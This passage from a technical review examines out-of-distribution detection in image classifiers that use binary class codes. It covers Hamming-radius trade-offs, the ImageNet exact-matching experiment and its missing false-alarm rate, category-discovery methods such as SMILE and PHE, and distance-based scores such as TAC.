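The radius also determines what happens to familiar images with wrong bits. Suppose every pair of class codes differs in at least d bits, and the detector accepts codes within radius t. An ID image with at most t wrong bits falls in its own class's ball, so the detector corrects the errors. An image with s wrong bits, where s is more than t, falls outside that ball. Its code is still at least d − s bits from every other class code, so it also falls outside the other balls as long as d − s is greater than t. The detector can therefore correct up to t errors and detect up to s if

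$$t + s < d, \qquad s \ge t$$

A coding-theory handout from UC San Diego gives an equivalent theorem with the same decoder, which finds the nearest codeword, accepts it if it is within distance t, and otherwise declares an error.

A 20-bit code with 1,024 words and d = 6 illustrates the trade-off. It can be built from the 24-bit extended Golay code, which has 4,096 words that differ from one another in at least eight bits. For any two positions, exactly 1,024 of these words have zeros in both. Keeping only those words and deleting the two positions, then any two others, leaves 1,024 words of 20 bits that still differ in at least six. A developer could assign 1,000 of them to the ImageNet classes.

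| Radius | Wrong bits corrected | Wrong bits always flagged | Share of all codes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1 to 5 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 to 4 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 1 or 2 | 3 | 20% |

At radius 2, an image whose code has four wrong bits may fall in another class's ball, and the detector would accept it with the wrong label. The balls also fill a fifth of the code space, which leaves a smaller region where OOD inputs can be rejected.

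LLC's 20-bit class codes are all distinct, but its training does not enforce any greater separation, so d could be as low as 1. In that case, neither t nor s can be more than zero. Among 1,000 random 20-bit codes, about 10 pairs would differ in one bit and about 90 in two. The learned codebook probably has more close pairs, because it gives similar classes similar codes. With a radius of 1, an instance code can be one bit from each of two class codes that differ in two bits, so the detector needs a way to break the tie.

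A larger d doesn't directly help with OOD inputs. The theorem is stated in terms of wrong bits, and an OOD image has no correct code to compare its bits with. At radius 0, for example, 1,000 class codes take up the same share of the space however far apart they are.

A system that has few classes or can use long codes can have far more redundancy. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* (2026) uses the redundancy of Hadamard codes to detect attacks and disturbances in the input. The length L of a Hadamard code is a power of two, and every pair of codes differs in exactly L/2 bits. For ten classes, a 16-bit Hadamard code has d = 8, so a detector could correct two wrong bits and flag three to five, while accepting only 2.1% of all possible 16-bit codes. But the code needs at least as many bits as there are classes, so 1,000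 classes would need 1,024 bits.

### Bit errors cluster in the same images

How often the rule flags familiar images depends on how the wrong bits are distributed across images. The 20-bit LLC network gets an average of 0.8 bits wrong per image, but these errors are concentrated in a minority of images. As a result, 68.8% of images match their class code, compared with 44% if the errors were independent.

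The accuracy figures of Kusupati and colleagues also bound the false-alarm rate. Exact decoding labels 68.82% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, and the detector accepts all of those, so it flags at most 31.2%. Minimum-Hamming decoding labels another 5.75% correctly. None of these images can have matched a class code exactly, because minimum-Hamming decoding would then have chosen the same wrong class as exact decoding. The detector therefore flags at least 5.75%. Minimum-Hamming decoding mislabels the other 25.4%. Of these, the detector accepts the images whose codes exactly match another class's code and flags the rest.

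If the images that minimum-Hamming decoding corrects have one or two wrong bits, those misclassified images have just under three on average. Two random 20-bit codes differ in ten bits on average, so the low number suggests that the network mostly confuses classes with similar codes, and that it gives some images all or nearly all of the wrong class's code.

Clustering makes a larger radius less useful than it first appears. The middle column below assumes independent errors.

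| Radius | Images within this distance of their own class code, if errors were independent | Images labelled correctly by LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 68.8% |
| 1 | 81% | 68.8% to 74.6% |
| 2 | 96% | 68.8% to 74.6% |

Since minimum-Hamming decoding is the same rule with an unlimited radius, no radius can label more than 74.6% of the images correctly. Raising the radius from 0 to 1 therefore increases the share of correctly labeled images by at most 5.75 points, while the detector accepts up to 21 times as many codes. False alarms might fall by more than 5.75 points, because accepting an ID image is correct for OOD detection even if the image is misclassified.

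The theory of noisy binary classifiers by Kumoi and colleagues helps explain why extra distance between codes may be less useful than the theorem suggests. The condition t + s < d holds however the errors arise, but an image is more likely to exceed s when something about its class disturbs many bits at once. Their experiments on CIFAR-100 compared a code that separates every pair of classes from the rest with a longer one that separates every group of three. The longer code had 2.5 to 4.5 times the Hamming distance, but its error rate was 0.2 percentage points higher. Its estimated effective distance, which accounts for correlated errors, was on average at most 1.04 times the shorter code's.

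The distance between codes still matters when they are very close. In a test with 16 ImageNet classes, Kumoi and colleagues measured the extra error compared with a reference decoder that used every available bit. This extra error fell from 1.5 percentage points at a minimum distance of 1 to about 0.1 at a distance of about 71, with most of the improvement reached by a distance of 24. They studied only the choice among known classes, so they report no miss rate for OOD inputs. Their results suggest that a codebook with no guaranteed spacing, like LLC's, offers less protection against confusing known classes with one another.

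### Treating unmatched codes as new classes

Some systems also assign rejected inputs to new classes. In *On-the-fly Category Discovery*, Du, Chang and colleagues (2023) train a network on labelled images from some classes, then give it a stream of images from both known and new classes. The network has to recognise the known classes and sort the remaining images into new ones, one image at a time. The researchers judged a distance threshold between classes impractical for images that arrive individually, so they treated each binary code as its own class. An image whose code has not been seen before therefore starts a new class.

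The first version was very sensitive to single bits. About 4,000 photographs of 200 bird species produced about 1,500 different 12-bit codes, or more than seven per species, compared with about 2,550 codes expected at random. Du and colleagues give the example of a hedgehog that hides its pointed mouth when it curls up. If one bit responds to the mouth, hiding it can flip that bit and put the animal in a separate class. In a detector that only rejects, the same flip would cause a false alarm.

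Their remedy, SMILE, gives the network two output layers. One predicts the sign of each number and the other its magnitude, and training uses the product of the two. The signs are meant to capture what all members of a class share, and the magnitudes to capture differences between individual images. Only the signs go into the code. An extra term in the training objective pushes the sign outputs towards +1 or −1, away from the cut-off at zero. SMILE reduced the number of inferred bird classes to 436.

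It also raised accuracy on the birds from 21.1% to 32.2%. This measure groups the images by code and keeps only the 200 largest groups, one for each species. It then pairs groups with species to get the most images right, and counts all other images as wrong. The score doesn't separate misses from false alarms. A photograph of a new species counts as wrong if the system mistakes it for a known species, or if the system correctly treats it as new but puts it in a group too small to keep.

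The labels used in training also affect which codes belong to no class. When Du and colleagues labelled the training birds by order, a much broader category than species, the network produced only 81 codes for the 200 species. Many species must have shared codes, so a new species could easily have the same code as a known one.

Zheng, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Prototypical Hash Encoding for On-the-Fly Fine-Grained Category Discovery*, found that SMILE's sensitivity grows with code length. Its accuracy on the birds fell from 32.2% with 12 bits to 13.2% with 256. But accuracy rose with length, from 38.7% to 48.6%, when they clustered the network's outputs before taking signs, with all the images available at once and the number of species given. The longer outputs contained more information about the species, but it was lost under exact matching because a single flipped bit could split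 a class. LLC's exact decoding gets worse beyond 20 bits for the same reason, though far more slowly.

Their own method, PHE, keeps the class codes apart and accepts a ball around each one. It represents each known class by ten learned reference points and derives the class code from their average. During training, it pulls the codes of images towards their class code and penalises any pair of class codes closer than a chosen distance. To choose that distance, Zheng and colleagues use the Gilbert–Varshamov bound from coding theory. It guarantees that a set of L-bit codes exists in which every pair differs in at least d bits, with at least

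$$\frac{2^L}{\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{L}{i}}$$

members. The proof picks codes one at a time. Each choice rules out only the codes fewer than d bits away, so picking can continue until those excluded regions cover the whole space.

With 12 bits, the bound guarantees 316 codes at d = 2 but only 52 at d = 3. PHE uses the smallest distance at which the guaranteed number does not exceed the number of classes, so it uses 3 for 200 bird species. The bound guarantees a distance of only 2 for that many classes, but it is conservative, and sets of 256 12-bit codes with distance 3 are known. In the earlier 20-bit example, the bound guarantees a distance of only 3 for 1,000 classes, while the shortened Golay code achieves 6.

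If d_max is the chosen distance, PHE accepts codes within a radius of

$$r = \max\big(\lfloor d_{\max}/2 \rfloor,\ 1\big)$$

For the birds, the radius is 1 with 12 bits, 2 with 16 bits and 5 with 32 bits. An image outside every ball starts a new class with its own ball. When d_max is even, a code halfway between two classes can belong to both. The error-correction theorem would require a radius one smaller in that case. In practice, accuracy hardly changed when Zheng and colleagues shuffled the order in which the images arrived.

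The table compares the two methods on the 200 bird species. The 12-bit class counts come from slides by Zheng and colleagues. Their count for SMILE is higher than the 436 that Du's team reported.

| Code length | Classes found by SMILE | Classes found by PHE | SMILE accuracy | PHE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 bits | 580 | 339 | 32.2% | 36.4% |
| 16 bits | 924 | 318 | 31.9% | 37.6% |
| 32 bits | 2,146 | 474 | 27.3% | 38.5% |
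| 64 bits | 2,910 | 493 | 22.6% | 38.1% |

PHE's accuracy stays nearly level as the codes get longer because its radius grows with them. Spacing the codes also matters. Accuracy on known birds fell from 55.8% to 43.4% without the terms that separate the class codes and push their bits towards +1 or −1. Zheng and colleagues attribute this drop to several classes ending up with the same code. Learning the codes mattered less here, since replacing them with fixed, well-spaced ones lowered overall accuracy by only about one point.

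PHE differs from SMILE in several ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the radius. A better test adds the Hamming ball to MDSH, an image-search method with well-spaced class codes fixed in advance. Each cell gives the accuracy with exact matching, then the accuracy with the Hamming ball.

| Images | Code length | All classes | Known classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 12 bits | 34.3%, 35.1% | 57.6%, 55.0% | 22.8%, 25.3% |
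| Birds | 32 bits | 27.4%, 35.5% | 40.8%, 47.8% | 20.7%, 29.3% |
| Cars | 12 bits | 28.8%, 29.8% | 60.2%, 56.1% | 13.7%, 17.1% |
| Cars | 32 bits | 25.8%, 29.5% | 47.8%, 56.2% | 15.2%, 16.6% |

The ball helped much more with 32 bits than with 12, where it even lowered accuracy on the known classes. The number of possible codes may explain the difference. With 100 known bird species, balls of radius 1 fill 32% of the 12-bit space, so many new birds may fall into them and get mixed in with the known species. Balls of radius 5 fill only 0.6% of the 32-bit space. A longer code can therefore tolerate more wrong bits while leaving more of the space unassigned, provided that training keeps the class codes far enough apart.

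Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) abandon binary codes in *TALON*, arguing that taking signs loses information and splits classes into fragments. Their method compares an image's full representation with the average for each class and starts a new class if the highest cosine similarity is below a threshold. It found 153 classes among the 200 bird species, so it merged some species instead of splitting them, and reached 45.5% accuracy. That result used CLIP, a stronger pretrained network than the one used for PHE's figures. With the same pretrained network as PHE, TALON scored 43.6% on birds against PHE's 36.4%, and 37.0% on cars against 31.3%. On food pictures, its lead was only about one point.

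TALON also updates the network and the class averages as images arrive, which PHE doesn't do, so the loss of information from binary codes may explain only part of the difference. *Learning through Creation* (2026) also avoids binary codes, while *Assignment-Driven Hash Learning* (2026) develops them further. Without binary codes, the system again needs a threshold that depends on the model. Wu and colleagues set the minimum similarity at 0.7 for one pretrained network and 0.75 for the other, and raising it makes the system declare more new classes.

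## The ImageNet test of exact code matching

The LLC paper contains one experiment on rejecting unfamiliar images. Kusupati and colleagues gave their 20-bit ResNet50 a mixture of ImageNet images and images from other collections, and flagged every image whose instance code didn't exactly match a class code. They compared this rule with two softmax thresholds. A threshold tuned on OOD images needed at least 3,000 of them to perform nearly as well as exact matching, which needed none. However, that number depends heavily on the mix of images in the experiment, and the paper doesn't report how many familiar images the rule rejected.

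### Images and detectors

The ID data were the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. One of the two OOD collections was ImageNet-750, with about 69,000 images from 750 classes that are in the much larger ImageNet-22K but not among the 1,000 classes the network was trained on. Wallingford, Kusupati and colleagues (2020), in *FLUID*, had assembled these classes to test systems that learn from a stream of images. Each stream combined 250 of the usual ImageNet classes with 750 new ones. Class sizes ranged from about ten images to about 900, so an average over the images mostly reflects the larger classes.

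The other OOD collection was MIT Places, which shows scenes such as bedrooms and forest paths. Kusupati and colleagues used about 18,000 validation images and counted all of them as OOD.

| Detector | Network | When it flags an image | OOD images needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | ResNet50 trained on 20-bit codes | Its code equals no class code | None |
| Tuned threshold | Standard ResNet50 | Its MSP is below the threshold with the best F1 on a tuning set | Varied, up to 10,000 |
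| Conservative threshold | Standard ResNet50 | Its MSP is below the average MSP of some OOD images plus one standard deviation | 50 |

Suppose the 50 OOD images have an average MSP of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.25 (invented numbers). The conservative threshold is then 0.70. If OOD scores followed a bell curve, this threshold would catch about 84% of OOD images. But the rule doesn't limit false alarms, because it uses no ID images.

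Kusupati and colleagues ran the comparison in two settings. In the first, the tuning set contained all 50,000 ID images and a varying number of OOD images, while the test set always contained the same 50,000 ID images and 10,000 random OOD images. The ratio of ID to OOD images therefore usually differed between the tuning and test sets. In the second, both sets contained the same number of OOD images, so the ratios matched.

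### What the 3,000 samples measure

In the first setting, exact matching did at least as well as both baselines, and the tuned threshold came close only with 3,000 or more OOD images. The experiment changes the number of OOD images and their ratio to ID images at the same time, so it doesn't show that 3,000 are needed to find a good threshold. A tuning set with 300 OOD images has 167 ID images for each OOD image, while the test set has five. Tuning for F1 on that tuning set favours a threshold that raises few false alarms, even if a less strict one would do better on the test set.

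The number of examples is a smaller problem, since with 1,000 OOD images the standard error of a measured miss rate is at most 1.6 percentage points. An engineer who knew the test mix could tune on those 1,000 images and 5,000 ID images, or keep all 50,000 ID images and give each OOD image ten times the weight. Either would remove the mismatch without new images. The 3,000 samples therefore mainly reflect the harm from tuning for the wrong mix.

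Kusupati and colleagues did set out to study that situation, and an operator often doesn't know the mix. But an unknown mix is also a problem for exact matching, because it has a fixed false-alarm rate, which suits some mixes better than others. The first setting has only one test mix, in which one image in six is OOD. A rule that raises many false alarms looks much better there than it would if one image in a hundred were OOD.

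The second setting is better evidence for class codes. Kusupati and colleagues found exact matching about as good as a threshold tuned for the right mix and on the same kind of outliers as in the test.

### F1 scores that don't fit the description

Kusupati and colleagues give the F1 scores only as curves. The F1 axis has labels from 0 to 0.20 in steps of 0.05, so all the curves apparently stay below 0.25. That is hard to reconcile with the test set they describe. With 50,000 ID and 10,000 OOD images, a detector that flags every image as OOD has a recall of 100% and a precision of 16.7%, which gives an F1 of 0.29. A threshold tuned for F1 on the same mix shouldn't score lower than that, because it could be set to flag every image.

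Counting ID images as positive doesn't explain the scale, since a detector that accepts everything would then have an F1 of 0.91. Either the test sets contained fewer OOD images than the description suggests, or the plotted score isn't the usual F1. A smaller share of OOD images could explain the scale. For example, a detector that catches half of the OOD images and flags 7.7% of the ID images has an F1 of 0.53 with 10,000 OOD images but only 0.19 with 1,000. Wallingford and colleagues reported scores between 0.01 and 0.27 in their tests, which they attributed to having 750 positives against about 90,000 negatives.

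The code that Kusupati, Wallingford and colleagues released doesn't settle the question, because its instructions cover the classification experiments but describe no script for OOD detection. The order of the curves may still be right, but readers can't use their heights to work out how many OOD images exact matching missed. If the test mix was different, the figure of 3,000 would probably change too.

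### The missing false-alarm rate

One of the paper's reviewers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, asked how the rule could be effective when only 69% of images match the code of their own class. Kusupati and colleagues called this "a valid concern" and replied that F1 accounts for performance on both ID and OOD images. That is true, but an operator also needs to know whether the errors are mostly false alarms or mostly misses, and the same F1 can come from either.

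As the previous section showed, the two decoding accuracies imply a false-alarm rate between 5.75% and 31.18%, or 2,875 to 15,590 of the validation images. The exact number depends on how many images in the last group below match another class's code.

| ID images | Number | What exact matching does |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with exact decoding | 34,410 | Accepts all of them |
| Correct only with minimum-Hamming decoding | 2,875 | Flags all of them |
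| Wrong with minimum-Hamming decoding | 12,715 | Accepts those that match another class's code and flags the rest |

The released model has slightly different accuracies, 68.9% and 74.5%, which give almost the same range.

The true false-alarm rate is probably well above the lower limit of 5.75%. Of the images that minimum-Hamming decoding labels correctly, 92.3% match a class code exactly. If the mislabelled images matched one equally often, the false-alarm rate would be 7.7%. They probably match less often, because they are likely to have some bits that could easily have taken the other value, and that would push the rate above 7.7%. Even 5.75% is more than the 5% false-alarm rate at which papers usually report miss rates.

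These limits also cap the F1. The next table assumes that exact matching catches every OOD image, and treats OOD as positive.

| OOD images in the test, with 50,000 ID images | Highest F1 with 2,875 false alarms | Highest F1 with 15,590 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| 3,000 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

With 100 OOD images, at least 96% of the flags would be false alarms, however well the codes separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Kusupati and colleagues told the reviewer that their method is "agnostic" to the ratio of ID to OOD images. That is true of the rule, but its F1 score depends on the ratio.

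The 12,715 false alarms in the last group are images that would have been mislabeled anyway, and many operators would prefer to have them flagged. Exact matching loses only 2,875 correct labels compared with minimum-Hamming decoding. For an operator who wants to reject both unfamiliar images and likely mistakes, the rule is therefore better than a false-alarm rate of up to 31% suggests. But every flagged ID image counts as an error in the experiment, as it would for an operator who pays someone to review each flag.

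### How fair the comparison was

Exact matching used a network trained on codes, while both baselines used a standard classifier, so the detectors differed in more than their rejection rules. If exact matching does better, the reason could be its rule, or that training on codes changed the network's representation in a way that helps any detector. In another experiment, Kusupati and colleagues added an ordinary linear classifier to the frozen code network. They could have separated the two explanations by applying a softmax threshold to that classifier, which would have compared the rules on nearly the same network.

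A more serious omission is the quantile rule, which sets the threshold from ID data alone and lets the operator choose the false-alarm rate. Both baselines need OOD images, so the experiment can only show that exact matching doesn't need them, which is also true of the quantile rule. With 50,000 ID images, Kusupati and colleagues could have set the softmax threshold to give the same false-alarm rate as exact matching, then compared how many OOD images each method missed.

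They also told a reviewer that their baselines were still the most competitive ones for OOD detection. That was doubtful by 2021, since ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, both introduced as improvements on the MSP, were already years old. The missing AUROC makes it harder to judge how strong the baseline was. Exact matching gives only a yes or no, so it has no full ROC curve, but the MSP does. Comparing detectors by F1 alone can also favour a different one than comparing them by AUROC. Wallingford and colleagues reported both measures in their earlier tests, where one detector had an AUROC of 0.92 and a best F1 of 0.20, while another had a lower AUROC, 0.78, and a higher F1, 0.27.

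The results also have no error bars. Random sampling of the test images adds little uncertainty, because with 10,000 OOD images the standard error of the miss rate is at most half a percentage point. Differences between training runs could matter more, but they can't be measured from a single codebook and network.

Some of the flaws favour the baseline. It used the same 50,000 ID images for tuning and testing, although a single threshold can hardly overfit to that many images. Its tuning outliers also came from the same collection as the test outliers, which an operator can't count on. Places has only about 18,000 images, so when 10,000 were used for tuning, at least 2,000 of the 10,000 test images were among them. Exact matching had none of this help, which makes its good results in the second setting more impressive.

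### Familiar objects in the OOD images

The Places test counts a photograph of a hayfield as OOD, but "hay" is one of ImageNet's classes, so a classifier that recognises the hay and accepts the picture is marked wrong. *In or Out?* reports that 59.5% of the Places test images contain ImageNet objects, as do 32.1% of a set of 50,000 images from ImageNet-22K classes outside the usual 1,000 (it calls the larger collection ImageNet-21K). Kusupati and colleagues selected the ImageNet-750 classes in much the same way, so checking that the classes don't overlap probably doesn't keep ImageNet objects out of those images either.

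The effect on F1 could be large. Suppose 59.5% of the OOD images really show known classes, and exact matching flags them as often as it flags ImageNet's own images. Even if it catches all the remaining OOD images, its F1 with 10,000 OOD images can't exceed 0.51 at the lower false-alarm limit or 0.37 at the upper one, compared with 0.87 and 0.56 for clean data. The baselines' F1 would fall too, though not necessarily by the same amount. It would fall more for a network that recognises background objects more reliably.

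Other researchers usually test on a smaller selection from Places. *MOS* (2021), a detection method for classifiers with many classes, uses 10,000 images from 50 categories chosen by hand because they don't appear in ImageNet. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) still uses this selection. Kusupati and colleagues don't describe any such filtering, so their Places results can't be compared directly with those in later papers.

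### No replication so far

Nobody appears to have published a replication of this experiment or a later ImageNet benchmark result for exact matching. *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023) is the closest follow-up, but it applies error-correcting codes to the much easier problem of classifying handwritten digits, with 16 networks that each predict one bit. Any two codewords differ in at least eight bits, so the system can correct up to three wrong bits. When set to correct none, it accepts only exact matches.

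At that strictest setting, it rejected a large majority of the OOD inputs, which were random noise and pictures of clothing. But an ensemble of 16 ordinary networks also rejected a large majority at its own strictest setting, so the codes weren't essential. A 32-bit version did better on OOD inputs, but it needed twice as many networks and did almost no better on clean digits. Clothing and noise are far-OOD for a digit classifier, and ten classes are much easier to keep apart than a thousand, so these results are weak evidence of how the method would perform on ImageNet.

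The missing ImageNet measurements would be easy to make. Kusupati and colleagues released the trained 20-bit network and its codebook, so one pass over the validation images would give the exact false-alarm rate. A researcher could then set the MSP threshold of a standard ResNet50 to give the same rate and count how many OOD images each detector misses, preferably on a test set with the familiar objects removed.

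## Distance to the nearest class code as a confidence score

Exact matching gives the operator no control over the false-alarm rate. Using the distance to the nearest class code as a score gives the operator that control, but someone then has to choose a threshold again.

### Rejection curves

In 1995, Dietterich and Bakiri already wanted their classifiers to decline doubtful inputs, as a mail-sorting system does when it passes an illegible envelope to a person. Each of their binary classifiers gives a probability q_j that bit j is 1. They compare these probabilities with the code h_c of each class using the L1 distance:

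$$d_c = \sum_{j=1}^{b} |q_j - h_{c,j}|$$

If every probability is 0 or 1, this is the Hamming distance. Otherwise, an uncertain bit counts as a fraction of an error. Their confidence measure is the gap between the smallest and second-smallest distances.

To test this measure, they drew rejection curves:

1. Classify every test example and record its confidence.
2. Reject the examples whose confidence is below θ, and measure accuracy on the rest.
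3. Raise θ from zero until no examples are left.

If the confidence measure is good, accuracy rises steadily as θ increases. With decision trees on the letter-pronunciation task, error-correcting codes were more accurate than every alternative at all rejection rates. With neural networks, accuracy climbed to 100% with a 61-bit code but fell at high rejection rates with a 159-bit code, so some of the longer code's most confident answers were wrong. Dietterich and Bakiri saw this drop in several cases with extremely long codes and had no explanation for it.

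Every test example belonged to a known class, so these curves show how well the gap identifies misclassified inputs, not unfamiliar ones. The gap is also relative, so an input can be far from every code and still be much closer to one than to the others.

### Total activation classifiers

Monteiro, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Constraining Representations Yields Models That Know What They Don't Know*, use the distance to the nearest code itself. Their total activation classifier (TAC) also reads the code from several layers of the network, not just the last:

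1. Give each class a random binary code, with 0 and 1 equally likely for every bit.
2. At each chosen layer, divide the features into slices of equal size.
3. Add up the activations in each slice, over all its features and all positions in the image. This gives one number per slice, and the numbers from all layers together form the activation profile.
4. Train the network so that the profile matches the code of the correct class.
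5. For a new input, output the class with the nearest code, and treat a large distance as low confidence.

For example, a slice might have three features with activations of 1.5, −0.4 and 1.1. They add up to 2.2, which the sigmoid function turns into 0.90. If the class code has a 1 in the position for this slice, the slice adds 0.10 to the L1 distance.

The codes can be very long. On ImageNet, TAC used 3,328 bits, one for each of 256 slices in each of 13 layers of a vision transformer. Random codes of that length differ in 1,664 bits on average, and the closest pair among 1,000 such codes should differ in roughly 1,530, whereas two of LLC's 20-bit codes may differ in only one bit.

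Training combines two losses. One is the binary cross-entropy for each bit, as in the second phase of LLC. The other applies a softmax to the distances, where y is the correct class and τ is a scaling constant:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}} = -\log \frac{e^{-d_y/\tau}}{\sum_c e^{-d_c/\tau}}$$

The softmax loss is easier to train, but like Dietterich and Bakiri's gap, it doesn't change when 2 is added to every distance, so it doesn't push the profile close to any code. The bit loss does, but using it alone made training unstable, especially with 1,000 or more classes. Monteiro and colleagues therefore minimise a weighted sum of the two, and found that giving the softmax loss ten times the weight of the bit loss worked consistently well.

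A developer can also add TAC to a classifier that is already trained. Small extra networks transform each layer's features before the slicing. Only these networks are trained, so the original classifier's predictions stay the same. On ImageNet, TAC's own predictions were 80.6% accurate, compared with 80.0% for the original. Kusupati and colleagues had much less success with a frozen network, but they used a single linear layer, 20 bits and exact decoding.

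Monteiro and colleagues describe profiles with values between 0 and 1, which would limit the L1 distance to 48 for their 48-bit CIFAR-10 code. But their plotted distances go well above 100, so they may have used the raw sums for the plots.

### An eight-bit example

Suppose the class codes are 11110000 for cats, 00111100 for dogs and 10001011 for horses. The outputs below are invented, and the cat code is the nearest in every row.

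| Input | Eight outputs | Instance code | Distance to nearest code | Gap to second nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat (ID) | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 11110000 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Blurred cat (ID) | 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 11010000 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Dog-like cat (ID) | 0.7, 0.7, 1, 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0, 0 | 11110000 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| First airplane (OOD) | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 11110000 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
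| Second airplane (OOD) | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 11010010 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

Exact matching wrongly flags the blurred cat because one output is slightly below 0.5, and it wrongly accepts the first airplane because all eight outputs are barely on the cat's side of 0.5. A Hamming ball of radius 1 would accept the blurred cat, but it would still accept the first airplane.

A threshold of 2 on the distance classifies all five inputs correctly, but the operator has to find it. At 1, the detector would flag two of the three cats, and at 2.5 it would accept the second airplane. No threshold on the gap works, because the dog-like cat and the second airplane have the same gap.

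LLC's network also produces a probability for each bit, so anyone could compute this distance for its 20-bit codes without retraining and use it to calculate the method's AUROC.

### What TAC detected

Monteiro and colleagues tested TAC on unfamiliar inputs with CLINC150, a set of 23,700 short requests to a virtual assistant, labelled by intent. They trained on the known intents and then tried to detect requests that fit none of them. They mainly compared TAC with the maximum logit score, which uses the classifier's largest logit. They also tested whether TAC could detect the classifier's mistakes on known classes in CLINC150, HWU64 (another set of requests) and ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC for each test.

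| What the score had to detect | TAC | Maximum logit | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen intents, CLINC150 | 97.28% | 97.00% | Not reported |
| Errors, CLINC150 | 93.25% | 91.36% | 90.56% |
| Errors, HWU64 | 89.25% | 89.36% | 89.39% |
| Errors, ImageNet | 89.41% | 53.69% | 80.74% |

TAC's lead on unseen intents is only 0.28 points, and its score comes from the distance measure that performed best. At the threshold where the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate, both rates were 7.2% for TAC and 8.2% for the maximum logit. An operator would need examples of unfamiliar requests to find that threshold.

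The lead on ImageNet is much larger, but it is in detecting mistakes on familiar images, and the setup was different. Monteiro and colleagues replaced the L1 distance with cosine similarity and used only the last layer's 256 bits, after finding that this worked better on held-out data. Reading codes from many layers therefore can't explain the lead. A simpler system that trained binary classifiers on the last layer alone had a higher AUROC, 90.06%, but its classification accuracy was 74.4%. The two AUROCs aren't strictly comparable, since a less accurate classifier makes different mistakes, some of which may be easier to detect. On CLINC150 and HWU64, the simpler system did worse than TAC on both measures.

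TAC offers little protection against an attacker with full access to the network and its codes, since its accuracy fell to 2.42% under the strongest attack.

### Choosing the cut-off

Someone still has to decide how large a distance is too large. For ImageNet, Monteiro and colleagues chose the threshold on labelled ID data by maximising

$$V = \frac{N_c - \omega N_i}{N}$$

Here N is the number of images, N_c and N_i are the numbers of accepted images that the classifier labels correctly and incorrectly, and ω is the penalty for accepting an error relative to the benefit of accepting a correct answer. Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly and ω is 4. Accepting every image gives a value of 0. If rejecting the 300 images farthest from their nearest class codes leaves 680 correct and 20 incorrect, the value rises to 0.60.

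They divided the ImageNet validation images into five parts, chose the threshold on four and applied it to the fifth, then repeated this for each part. TAC gave a higher value than the MSP or the maximum logit over a wide range of costs. Choosing the threshold this way requires no OOD samples, but like the rule in the arc-welding study, it suits unfamiliar inputs only if their scores are similar to those of misclassified familiar inputs. An operator who cares more about false alarms could apply the quantile rule to the same distances.

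Girish, Suri and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Discovery and Attribution of Open-world GAN Generated Images*, set a separate cut-off for each class. Their system identifies which image generator produced a picture and looks for generators it hasn't seen before. It gives each picture a 2,048-bit code:

1. Take the network's 128 features for the picture and shuffle them in a fixed random order.
2. Compare the first two, and record which is larger as one bit.
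3. Repeat with 2,048 different orders.

The code depends only on the rank order of the features, not their size. A picture's distance from a class is its average Hamming distance from the pictures already in that class. Each class's cut-off is a percentile of the distances within it, the 90th by default, so classes that vary more get a looser cut-off. If a picture is beyond the cut-off for every class, the system treats it as coming from a new source.

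The detector accepted 86.97% of pictures from known sources and flagged 99.87% of those from unknown sources. Retraining may partly explain the low miss rate, because the system groups the unfamiliar pictures and adds these groups to its training data before the next pass. In a separate test with smaller pictures, its miss rate fell from 10.7% on the first pass to 0.9% on the fourth.

Setting each class's cut-off at the 90th percentile doesn't guarantee a 10% false-alarm rate. In the smaller-picture test, the rate rose from 8.3% to 17.1% over the four passes. New pictures tend to lie farther from a class than the pictures used to set its cut-off, which raises the rate. But a picture needs to be close to only one class to avoid a false alarm, which lowers it.

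The method also did well as a general detector. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, its FPR95 was lower than ODIN's on six of seven OOD datasets, two of which were random noise. On resized Tiny ImageNet images, its FPR95 was 20.2%, compared with 57.0% for ODIN. ODIN's was lower on the seventh, cropped photographs of scenes, at 18.6% compared with 32.1%.

### Hyperdimensional class descriptors

Hyperdimensional computing represents things as vectors with thousands of dimensions, where two random vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular. Wilson, Fischer and colleagues use this in *Hyperdimensional Feature Fusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection* to combine many layers of an existing network without retraining it. They project each layer's features into a shared space of 10,000 dimensions, using random matrices that preserve angles, and add the results to get one vector per image. They then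 add these vectors over each class's training images to get a class descriptor. Unlike TAC's codes, the descriptors aren't binary and come from the data. The detector flags an image if the angle between its vector and the nearest descriptor is above a threshold.

With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, the distance to the nearest class code had an average AUROC of 96.2% over 11 out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets, compared with 93.7% for the maximum softmax probability (MSP). But on CIFAR-100, the only near-OOD dataset, its AUROC was 75.4%, compared with 87.8% for the MSP. Wilson and colleagues think the CIFAR-100 images had features too similar to those of the known classes.

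"Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Codes and Without Tuned Thresholds" also measures how much the choice of threshold matters, using a network trained with a special loss that separates the classes. Any threshold between about 18 and 29 degrees gave an F1 within 5% of the best on every far-OOD dataset, but CIFAR-100, which is near-OOD, needed a much smaller angle. An operator could therefore choose a reasonable threshold for far-OOD inputs without tuning it precisely, but the detector would then accept many near-OOD inputs as in-distribution.

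### Code-distance scores since 2025

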